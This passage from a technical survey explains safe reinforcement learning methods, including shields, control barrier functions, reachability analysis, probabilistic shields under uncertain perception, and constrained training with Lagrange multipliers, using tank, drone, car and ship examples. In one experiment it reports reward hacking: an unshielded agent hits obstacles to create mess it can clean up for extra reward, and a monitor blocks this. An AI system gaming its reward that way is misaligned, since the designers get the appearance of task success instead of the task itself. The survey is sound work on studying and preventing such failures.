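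Replacement requires the least, since it needs only one safe action. Masking needs the whole safe range, and the published version assumes this range is a box with the same centre as the full range. The tank's safe range of 0 to 0.5 does not share that centre, but the rescaling still works. In higher dimensions, a box may leave out many safe actions.

Projection tends to push the system to the edge of its safe range. If the valve lets in 0.5 litres and nobody draws water, the level reaches 99, where the only safe inflow is 0. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very little choice of safe actions. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection without a solution, so the program needed a fallback.

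They compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor in place against random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. No agent with a safety function left the safe states. Without a safety function, three of the five algorithms produced quadrotor policies that still had violation rates of 94 to 96% after training.

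The pendulum task hardly separated the methods. With TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, every variant ended with an average reward between −0.07 and −0.09, and the agent without a safety function scored −0.07. The quadrotor task showed larger differences. These are the rewards after training for four of the algorithms, where values closer to zero are better:

| Learning algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
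|---|---|---|---|
| proximal policy optimisation (PPO), continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| deep Q-learning | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Replacement did best on average, but projection did best with one algorithm and masking with another, and results for a single combination of method and algorithm often varied as much as the methods differed from each other. The comparison covered only two small control tasks, which is weak evidence for a general ranking. Replacement's simplicity is at least as good a reason to use it as its average performance, and a designer who already has the equations for projection has little reason to switch.

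How the agent learns from a correction mattered as much as the correction method. When continuous PPO with random replacement credited the reward to the replacement action, the trained quadrotor agent still needed correction in 86% of steps and scored −0.43. Crediting the reward to the agent's proposed action instead, with a penalty for each correction, lowered the rate to 10% and raised the score to −0.28. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, which excludes random replacements. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and crediting the replacement action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions.

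### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Propositions such as *high* reduce a tank's level to true or false and discard how close it is to the limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the numbers by using inequalities as its basic statements, and its operators have time limits. For example, "the tank reaches 60 litres within two minutes" becomes F[0,120] (level ≥ 60), with time in seconds.

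Each run also receives a robustness score, which measures how far it is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. For "the gap stays above 2 metres", a program subtracts 2 from each gap and takes the smallest result. Gaps of 5, 4, 2.5 and 3 metres leave margins of 3, 2, 0.5 and 1, so the run scores 0.5. For "eventually", the program takes the largest margin, because the condition has to hold only once. For "and" it takes the smaller of two scores, for "or" it takes the larger, and for "not" it reverses the sign. A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it does not.

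A score of 0.5 means that the run would still satisfy the formula if every true gap were 40 centimetres smaller than measured. Scores are harder to interpret when a formula combines different quantities. If a car is 0.5 metres from its distance limit and 3 km/h from its speed limit, "and" returns 0.5. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, the distance margin is 50, so "and" returns 3. Changing the unit never changes whether the formula holds, but it can change which limit counts as closer, which matters for methods that use the score as a reward.

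### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h turns a limit on states into a limit on actions. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, like the margin in the gap example. The action must keep the margin from shrinking too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive decay rate. For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding condition is h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now), with α at most 1. If the margin is 10 metres and α is 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most 2 metres in this step. If it shrinks by the full amount each time, the limit falls to 1.6 metres in the next step and 1.28 metres in the one after. The margin can approach zero but never becomes negative.

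Suppose a car follows another that is driving at 20 metres per second, and its controller can set its speed directly. With α = 0.2 per second, the condition allows the following car up to 22 metres per second when the margin is 10 metres, and up to 20.2 when it is 1 metre. The agent can choose any speed up to this limit. If it chooses a higher one, the system solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest reduction that satisfies the condition.

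Real cars cannot change speed instantly, so if the car in front brakes hard, the condition may require more deceleration than the brakes can deliver. A usable barrier function must account for the braking distance, and finding such a function is the difficult part of the method. Krasowski and colleagues warn that moving obstacles make this harder, and that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

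*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) derives barriers from a formula. In its example, which has three circular regions, a robot must visit region c and either a or b, but must not enter a or b before c. An automaton tracks the robot's progress. Until the robot reaches c, entering a or b would put the automaton in an error state, so the method places a barrier around each. It removes both barriers once the robot has visited c.

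A second function pulls the robot towards its next goal. If the pull conflicts with a barrier, the program relaxes the pull and keeps the barrier, so the robot may fail to finish its task.

The formulas in this method cannot contain "always", so the designer must supply permanent limits as separate barriers. The designer also needs equations for the system's motion in which the action enters linearly. The guarantee fails if the equations are wrong, if two barriers require incompatible actions, or if the motors are too weak to do what a barrier requires. It can also fail between steps, because the condition with dh/dt must hold at every instant, while a computer updates the action only at intervals.

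### Visits with a deadline

Barriers can also make a robot reach a place on time. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses them to enforce timed visits while the agent is still learning, for instance so that a drone recharges without human help. The charger may be moving along a route the agent does not know.

For a single visit, the barrier function is the time to spare:

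time left − (distance now + charger's top speed × time left) / (robot's top speed − strongest disturbance)

The second term is the longest the trip could take if the charger drives away at full speed. Suppose the charger is 100 metres away and can move at 1 metre per second, the robot can fly at 6 metres per second, wind can slow the robot by 1 metre per second, and 60 seconds remain. The charger could move 60 metres further away in that time, so the robot might have to fly 160 metres at 5 metres per second. That would take 32 seconds and leave 28 to spare. The agent can explore while there is plenty of spare time, but as it runs out, the program steers the robot more and more firmly towards the charger. If the robot has several visits to make, the program first finds an order in which the robot can make them all, then monitors the most urgent one.

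In the first simulation, the robot had to reach one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. It met this requirement in 99.56% of cases over all of training. In the second, the robot had to reach each of two randomly moving targets within a set period and stay with it for ten steps, and also visit a charger every 110 steps. It met these requirements in 95.2% of cases. In both simulations, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one because it had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward.

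Yüksel and colleagues present the formula as a hard constraint, but the agent misses almost 5% of its requirements, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold. When the robot cannot fly fast enough to satisfy the barrier condition, the program relaxes the condition and the robot arrives late. A theorem limits the delay in terms of the amount of relaxation, but the program sets that amount as it runs, so the designer does not know the limit in advance. This is acceptable for a drone with some battery in reserve, but if a deadline must never be missed, the designer would have to build in extra time.

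The method accepts STL formulas in which every operator has a finite time limit, and it works with any learning algorithm. The agent learns without a model, but the barrier needs a simple one, which assumes that the robot can move in any direction at any moment and that the designer knows the top speeds and the strongest disturbance. A car that has to turn first would need a more cautious calculation, which Yüksel and colleagues outline but do not work out.

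### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system could enter. Suppose the tank's gauge shows that the level is between 97.3 and 97.5 litres, and the agent's next action would add 0.5 litres. Up to 1 litre may flow out over the next second, so the level will then be between 96.8 and 98.0 litres. This range is entirely between 1 and 99, so the action is safe.

Checking one step ahead is enough for the tank because there is a safe inflow at every level in that range. A car needs a longer prediction, so a program can check a plan in which the car takes the agent's next action and then brakes to a standstill. If the program can verify that this plan is safe, the car takes the action. If not, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre that the program verified one step earlier.

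This method has two main versions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis solves a game against the worst possible disturbance, similar to the game used to build a shield, but with continuous states. It can handle safe sets of any shape, but Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible beyond four state variables. Set-based analysis encloses the reachable states in simple shapes such as boxes. Its computing time usually grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but the shapes include some states the system could never reach. If they include too many, the program rejects useful actions. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands still at an urban intersection because no other action passes the check.

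Both versions are designed for requirements of the form "reach this region and avoid that one". They need equations of motion and firm bounds on every disturbance. The guarantee fails if a gust or measurement error exceeds the bound assumed in the analysis.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) extends the approach to longer formulas. For each history and action, the method computes the highest robustness score that the run could still achieve. A filter allows the action if this score is at least zero and otherwise replaces it with the highest-scoring action. As a result, the run can still satisfy the formula after every step.

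As with a shield, the agent can still put off a task forever if it has no deadline. In an example from So and colleagues, the goal is always one step away, so the filter never stops the agent from staying where it is. The guarantee holds if the formula has no "until" or "eventually", or if each of them has a deadline.

So and colleagues also tested the filter on a small drone that had to fetch materials and reach a worksite. The drone crashed or got stuck when it had no filter or one that only prevented collisions. It completed the task when the filter enforced the whole formula. However, the formula contains "eventually" and "until" without deadlines, so the guarantee does not cover this case. The method also assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state, so it does not account for wind.

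### Safety conditions proved for all values at once

A theorem prover can establish a safety condition for every speed and distance without dividing them into steps or boxes. Fulton and Platzer, whose work Krasowski and colleagues summarise, do this with differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. A typical statement to prove is

*init* → [(*ctrl*; *plant*)\*] *safe*

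where *init* describes the starting conditions, *ctrl* the actions the controller may choose, *plant* the equations of motion, and *safe* the requirement. The star repeats the two steps any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The statement therefore says that a system that starts in *init* stays safe whichever permitted actions the controller chooses.

Consider a vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and chooses a new acceleration a once a second. It can always stop in time if

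v + a/2 + (v + a)² / 10 < distance to the wall

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers in the next second, and the last is the braking distance after that. At 10 metres per second, coasting requires more than 20 metres, and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires more than 25.4. With 24 metres available, the vehicle may coast but not accelerate at that rate. A program derives a controller monitor from this kind of proof, and the monitor checks the condition before each action. A second monitor compares the vehicle's actual motion with the equations and detects when they no longer match.

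These proofs suit requirements of the form "always safe". Fulton and Platzer apply them to agents that choose from a finite set of actions. Someone has to write explicit equations of motion for the logic and guide the proof. In Fulton and Platzer's first version, the guarantee depends on the initial model being correct. In a later version, the designer can supply several models, and the guarantee holds as long as one of them is correct throughout.

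*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends these monitors to agents whose only input is camera images. An object detector finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and the monitor checks each action against those positions. The agent learns from the whole image, so nobody has to label the objects that only affect the reward. The detector needed just one picture of each object and one background. A program made its training images by pasting the objects onto the background in different places.

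The researchers compared this method with ordinary PPO on four simple simulated tasks:

| Task | Violations in training, PPO | Violations in training, with monitor | Reward, PPO | Reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| follow a car at a fixed distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| reach a goal past obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
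| clean up and reach a goal past obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, the agent can cheat by hitting obstacles, which creates new mess that it can clean up for more reward. The monitor prevents this by blocking the collisions.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The detector's error must stay below a known limit. The starting state must be safe, and every safe action must leave another safe action available. The equations of motion must cover everything that can happen, and the description of the controller must cover everything the agent can do. In the wall example, a position error of up to 1 metre raises the required distance for coasting from 20 to 21 metres. If the detector misses the wall altogether, increasing the required distance does not help. The tests used simple drawings, in which the detector is much less likely to miss an object than on a real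 road.

### Traffic rules at sea

Collision avoidance at sea brings several of these methods together. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, train an agent to steer a vessel under the international collision regulations. They write the rules in a temporal logic with time limits. If another vessel is crossing and the agent's vessel has to give way, the formula is roughly

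G(*crossing* → F[0, r+m] *turn* ∧ F[r, r+2m] ¬*collision course*)

where r is the time needed to recognise the situation and m the time for a manoeuvre. The vessel must make a clear turn to the right by the first deadline and be off the collision course by the second. Like the German road rules, the regulations leave it to the programmer to choose numbers for r and m.

Other formulas cover meeting head-on, overtaking, and holding course when the other vessel must give way. The emergency rule takes priority over all of them, and any duty to give way takes priority over holding course. A six-state automaton tracks which rule applies, and the agent may choose only actions that a program has verified for that state. When the vessel must hold its course, it has only one allowed action.

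Under the ordinary rules, the program assumes that the other vessel keeps its course and speed. To detect emergencies, it instead computes every position the other vessel could reach, given its maximum speed and acceleration. If this region overlaps the agent's path, an emergency controller takes over.

In simulated encounters, the agent never broke the formalised rules or collided during or after training. Agents that only received rewards for following the rules still broke them often and had collisions after training. The proof covers compliance with the formulas but does not rule out a collision. In an emergency, the regulations require a vessel to minimise the risk but do not define what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff could design reasonable emergency manoeuvres but not verify them.

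The proof also assumes exact measurements of the other vessel and open water with only two powered vessels. If there is a third, the regulations can require the agent to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another. They do not specify which duty comes first, so any formula that resolves the conflict would express a rule chosen by the programmer.

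## Enforcing a formula when dynamics or perception are uncertain

The proof for the vessel assumes exact measurements of the other vessel and firm limits on how it can move. Many systems have neither. The dynamics may be uncertain, as when the tank's water supply can surge by an amount that nobody can bound and the agent cannot be sure what will happen if it opens the valve. There may also be uncertainty about perception. If the gauge shows 90 litres when the tank holds 97, the labelling function may report the wrong propositions. This problem needs its own remedy, because better statistics on surges do not make the gauge more accurate.

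### Shields that allow a small risk

If surges have no upper limit, a hard shield finds no winning strategy for the tank, because opening the valve might cause an overflow at any level and leaving it closed could empty the tank. A probabilistic shield allows actions whose risk is small enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes an early version that computes the risks by probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a formula is to hold in a model with known probabilities.

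Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical rule. The shield allows action a in state s if

P(the next h steps are safe | s, a) ≥ 1 − θ

where h is the number of steps to look ahead and θ is the risk limit. The probability assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after taking a.

A shield that limits the risk of each step does not limit the risk of the whole run. If it allows actions with a 1% risk, the agent may take one at every step. Over 100 steps, with independent risks, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The designer could lower the limit to 0.01% per step, which keeps the total over 100 steps at about 1%. But the shield would then block a single action with a 0.5% risk, even if the agent took no risks afterwards.

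When no action meets the limit, Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows any action that is nearly as safe as the safest one. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that comparing actions with the safest one gives no guarantee for the whole run, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. A shield that strictly applies the limit avoids this problem but can leave the agent with no allowed action.

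### Limiting the risk of the whole run

To limit the total risk, a shield has to enforce a rule that depends on the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can play safe or take a risky action that fails 10% of the time. The last stage carries a 10% risk of failure whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10% if the agent plays safe twice, 19% if it takes one risky action and 27.1% if it takes two. With a limit of 20%, the shield should allow the risky action at the second stage only if the agent played safe at the first.

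Memory alone does not let a shield allow every safe policy and block every unsafe one. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that destroys the robot, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of losing it. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one of the rooms meets this limit, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore allow the bad exit in both rooms. But then it also allows a policy that always takes the bad exit, which is certain to destroy the robot. The shield observes only the room the robot entered, but whether the policy is safe also depends on what the robot would have done in the other room.

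Heck and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. With a limit of 0, ordinary hard shields do both.

The designer therefore has to give up either enforcement of the limit or some of the agent's freedom. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the situations chance did not lead it to. It never blocks a safe policy, but it allows the bad exit in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It enforces the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a hard shield did.

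A better compromise is to allow the bad exit in one room and forbid it in the other. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it cannot allow any further policy without breaking the limit. To approach saturation, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through recorded choices one by one. They add a choice if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit.

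The program can also do this while the agent is running, but it must update the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield at every step, it would allow the bad exit in whichever room the robot had entered, and the robot would never survive.

The experiments covered small grid worlds and a power management problem. These are the results for a simulated delivery drone that ignores safety, with a limit of 20%:

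| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| limit on the added risk of each step | 24.0% | 100% |
| hard shield | 0% | 20.7% |
| built from recorded choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| built while the agent runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| built from recorded choices, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The per-step limit had no effect here, since the drone also failed 24% of the time without a shield. In the power management problem, the same kind of shield left the risk at 47.9% when the limit was 1%. The new shields kept the risk within their limits, but their advantage over a hard shield varied. For a drone that acted at random, the shield built from recorded choices allowed almost exactly as much as the hard shield. All these guarantees assume that the designer knows the exact probability of every outcome.

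### Giving the agent a violation budget

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the two-room problem by making the agent commit itself in advance. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the risk limit p. With each action, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. If its current budget is y, the shield allows action a only if

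Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

where the sum runs over all next states. Each v(s′) must be at least the lowest violation probability that the agent can achieve from s′. A state in which the run has already broken the formula therefore needs a budget of 1. Since the average budget never grows, the probability of reaching such a state is at most p.

In the two-room example, the robot has a budget of 50% before it enters a room. It can assign 100% to room 1 and 0% to room 2, the reverse, or 50% to each. With 50% in each room, it may toss a coin and take the bad exit on heads. Each safe policy corresponds to some division of the budget. The impossibility result still holds, because it concerns shields that receive only the agent's choices of action, without any commitment about the other room.

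Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows meets the limit. They also prove that one of these policies earns as much reward as the best safe policy, apart from an error that disappears when the program computes the lowest achievable risks exactly. The second result requires a model that does not merge states whose differences matter.

The method accepts any LTL safety formula together with a limit on the probability of breaking it, but whether that limit can be met depends on the period the formula covers. If the daily risk of overflow can't be reduced below some fixed level above zero, the tank will eventually overflow with probability 1, and no shield can enforce "the tank never overflows, with probability 99%". The designer can make the requirement achievable by limiting it to one day or one year.

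### Learning the probabilities from samples

When the probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them by trying each action many times in each state, preferably in a simulator. Suppose it opens the valve 100 times at a certain level and no surge occurs. The estimated probability of a surge is 0%, but the true probability could easily be 1% or 2%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, which in this case runs from 0% to 3.6% at 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and no surge, the upper end falls to 0.37%.

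These figures apply to a single transition. If the model has 1,000 transitions and all the intervals must be correct at the same time, with 95% confidence, each interval has to be wider. The upper end after 100 samples then rises from 3.6% to 10%.

A robust shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true values, the limit also holds in the real environment. But no number of samples can prove an outcome impossible, so the designer must state which outcomes can occur or give a minimum probability for those that can.

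Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of that level with small and medium samples. With very few samples, the intervals in one task were so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety figure comes from 15 test runs for each of three training runs. This is too few to confirm a small probability, so the support for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof.

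Sampling every action in every state includes trying the dangerous ones, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a real tank. Brorholt and colleagues start with a cautious shield and update it as the agent gathers data. In their example, the risk limit is 20% and an action's risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that could show it is acceptable. A shield that interprets the interval optimistically allows the action, which may break the limit.

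A shield can also be computed from data recorded from an existing controller. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a robust shield from a fixed dataset and then trains a policy without any new trials. The shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case rewards, especially when data was scarce. The formula is ¬*unsafe* U *target*, and the designer must supply the unsafe states and the possible transitions. The shield's risk limit applies to each state separately, without counting earlier risk, so it does not bound the risk of the whole run.

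### Reweighting actions by their estimated safety

All these methods assume the current state is known. A car with a camera has only a neural network's estimate, such as an 80% probability of an obstacle ahead. A hard shield needs a yes or no, so someone has to round this number, and the shield then treats 51% and 99% alike.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, keep the number. They write the safety rules as a logic program in which facts and rules can have probabilities. The program calculates how likely each action is to be safe, and the shield changes the policy π to

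π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

where P_π(safe | s) is the probability that an action chosen by the original policy is safe. Suppose the network reports an 80% probability of an obstacle ahead and a 10% probability of one to the side. If driving into an obstacle always causes a crash and braking is always safe, the calculation is:

| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
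|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| turn | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.474 |
| brake | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.351 |

The products add up to 0.57, the original chance of a safe step. Dividing each product by 0.57 gives the new probabilities, which raise the chance of a safe step to 81%. The car still accelerates more than one time in six. If it faced the same situation ten times, its chance of getting through all ten safely would be only about 13%.

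The rules can also be uncertain. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), Yang explains the method with a rule that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. If there is an 80% chance of an obstacle, accelerating has a 28% chance of being safe (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28).

Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe according to the program's own estimates. But reweighting depends only on how safe the actions are relative to each other, so if every action has a 20% chance of being safe, the policy doesn't change. The method becomes a hard shield only when every safety probability is 0 or 1.

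The formula is smooth, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in the policy affects the shielded result. The agent can therefore learn that an action is unsafe without trying it. Yang, Marra and colleagues also add a penalty for policies that remain unsafe after reweighting. In three simple games with detectors that were over 99% accurate, their agent committed 51% fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 24.5% fewer than one whose shield rounded the detectors' outputs to yes or no.

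In the racing game, the rounding shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect detectors. The detectors located the grass but did not measure the car's speed, so the rules could not predict whether the car would stay on the track. Reweighting halved the violations. It left the agent some freedom to act against the incomplete rules, which helped here but would be a weakness if the rules were right.

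The method works with a finite set of actions and needs rules describing their immediate effects on safety, but not a full model of the environment. Looking further ahead makes the program much larger. In a version of *Pac-Man*, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%. At four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for one step.

### Longer courses of action

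A car can accelerate towards a green light without immediate danger and then be too close to stop when the light turns red. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reweighting whole courses of action, called options, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". If an option has five steps and each is 95% safe, the option is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, safe.

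The agent cannot calculate this product in advance without a model of where each step leads. It therefore learns an estimate from experience. For an option o that takes action a in state s and leads to s′, it moves its estimate towards

P(safe | s, a) · (e + (1 − e) · P(safe | s′, o))

where e is the probability that the option ends at s′. The logic program supplies the safety of the current step, and the agent's own estimate supplies the safety of the rest. Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps.

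Tests of the method used a simulated city where a car had to avoid pedestrians. In one map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time instead of taking the chosen one, so it could not always brake or turn in time. An agent that learned the safety estimates during training committed 75% fewer violations than one that looked only one step ahead. With estimates learned beforehand, the reduction was 98%. The 75% figure is more relevant to a machine without a simulator, because learning the estimates beforehand requires earlier experience. On a larger map, the one-step agent committed few violations but never learned to reach its goal, while agents using either version of the new method learned to reach it.

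The designer has to supply the options, and the experiments used correct rules and error-free sensors. The estimate covers only the current option, so risks still add up over a long journey. The reweighted policy can still choose an unsafe option.

### How a wrong proposition defeats a correct formula

The proof that reweighting never reduces safety relies on accurate estimates. In the car example, if there is an obstacle ahead but the network gives it a probability of only 1%, the shield treats accelerating as 99% safe and raises the probability of choosing it from 50% to 51%. The true chance of a safe step then falls from 47% to 46%, even though the rule about obstacles is correct and the program applies it correctly. A hard rule fails in the same way if the tank's gauge never reads *high*.

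The logic program also treats its basic facts as independent unless the rules connect them. If two cameras each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time, the program computes a 0.01% chance that both miss. In fog, both may fail together, and the true figure could be close to 1%. A high accuracy score does not reveal such errors. A designer can test the probabilities on labelled images. About 80% of the images to which the network assigns an 80% chance of an obstacle should contain one.

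Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, include the perception system's error rates in the shield. They assume that the dynamics are known and use labelled data to estimate an interval for how often the perception system reports each observation in each true state. Their shield uses the history of actions and observations to calculate a range for the probability of each true state, and it allows an action only if the action is safe enough throughout that range.

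Their worked example fits the tank. Suppose the probability that the tank has room for more water is between 40% and 60%. The gauge reports "room" between 70% and 90% of the time when there is room, and between 20% and 40% of the time when there isn't. After such a report, Bayes' rule puts the probability of room between

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54% and 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87%

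If opening the valve is safe only when there is room, a shield that requires 60% certainty blocks the action, because the probability that there is room could be as low as 54%.

The guarantee weakens quickly over time. If the shield requires certainty β at each step, and an allowed action keeps the system safe with probability γ, the theorem guarantees that all H steps are safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. Even with β = 0.95, the strictest setting tested, and γ = 1, the bound is only 36% over 20 steps.

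Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields on a simulated taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. Each run lasted 20 steps and ended early if the aircraft left the safe area or the shield blocked every action. They adjusted each shield to minimise failures:

| Shield uses | Failed | No action left | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
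| history, with a single estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| history, with an interval for each error rate | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The intervals reduced failures, but the aircraft still failed in a quarter of runs. In a pole-balancing task where the observations almost identified the true state, 97 to 99% of runs finished safely whichever shield was used. A better camera may therefore help more than a more elaborate shield. The interval calculation was also too slow for the two larger tasks, pole-balancing and a grid world with limited fuel.

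The method measures error rates separately for each state, so they remain valid if the new agent visits some states more often than the agent that collected the data. They can become wrong if conditions change, for example if limescale builds up in the tank's gauge. A stuck gauge causes a further problem because the calculation treats each reading as new evidence. If the gauge sticks at 50 litres, each repeated reading can raise the shield's estimate of the probability that the tank has room, even as the water rises. A second gauge of a different type could reveal the fault, since the two readings would start to differ.

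## Training under a limit on expected cost

Training an agent under a limit on expected cost requires only a program that checks at each step whether something has gone wrong, whereas a shield needs some description of where each action can lead. However, the agent learns to avoid violations by committing them, and the limit applies to an average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it.

The underlying mathematical problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is an ordinary Markov decision process with a limit d and a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The agent must find a policy π that maximises its expected return J(π) while keeping its expected total cost J_C(π) at or below d. A designer with several requirements can give each one its own cost and limit.

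### How a multiplier puts a price on violations

Many training methods for CMDPs use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is never negative and acts as the price of one unit of cost. They combine reward and cost in a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

If λ were fixed, maximising L would be the same as training with a penalty of λ. Instead, the program adjusts the price as training goes on. Each round has three steps:

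1. The agent follows its current policy for a while, and the program records the rewards and costs.
2. The program changes the policy to increase L at the current price.
3. The program adds η · (J_C(π) − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to 0 if the result is negative.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises when the cost is above the limit and can fall when it is below. For the second step, many programs train two neural networks, as *SGPC* (2026) describes. One estimates the future reward of each action, and the other estimates its future cost.

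In the earlier tank example, keeping the water near the brim saved 2 units of reward a day but caused an overflow one day in a hundred. Suppose the designer accepts one overflow in 1,000 days, so d = 0.001 per day, and each training round simulates 1,000 days. The penalty per overflow, λ, starts at 0, so the agent keeps the water near the brim and exceeds the limit by 0.009 overflows per day. With a step size of 1,000, λ rises by 9 each round. After 23 rounds it reaches 207, and the average penalty is 2.07 units a day. This is more than the 2 units saved, so the agent switches to a lower level. The designer did not have to calculate beforehand that the agent would switch once λ passed 200. However, the tank has overflowed about 230 times by then, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

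At the lower level the tank never overflows, so λ falls by 1 each round until it is below 200, and the agent then keeps the water near the brim again for a round. From then on it does this one round in ten. Over ten rounds this averages exactly one overflow in 1,000 days, but the policy the designer gets depends on when training stops.

A policy that picks the brim at random on 10% of days would meet the limit exactly and earn the most reward. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021) note that the best policy for a CMDP may have to be random in this way. They treat training as a game between one player who chooses the policy and another who chooses λ. Their algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible result, but it may violate the constraint by a small amount.

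The swings can be larger with neural networks, which take time to respond to a new λ. A common remedy adjusts λ based on the current violation and how fast the cost is changing, as well as on past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances and reduces the swings further. Other methods learn a separate λ for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the swings worse, partly because the network that outputs λ can set it too high in safe states near a hazard.

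### Turning a formula into a cost

For a state-action rule, the program assigns a cost of 1 whenever the agent takes a forbidden action. For a history rule, it runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment and assigns a cost of 1 when the automaton reaches its error state. As before, the agent also needs the automaton's state as an input.

An automaton never leaves its error state, so assigning a cost to every step spent there would penalize early violations more than late ones. The program should instead assign the cost once, when the automaton enters that state. It can then end the run, or reset the automaton to count further violations.

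Discounting also gives late violations less weight than early ones. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for only 0.7% of its undiscounted cost. A policy certain to break the rule at that step would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.01. If a rule must hold throughout a long run, the designer should count costs without a discount.

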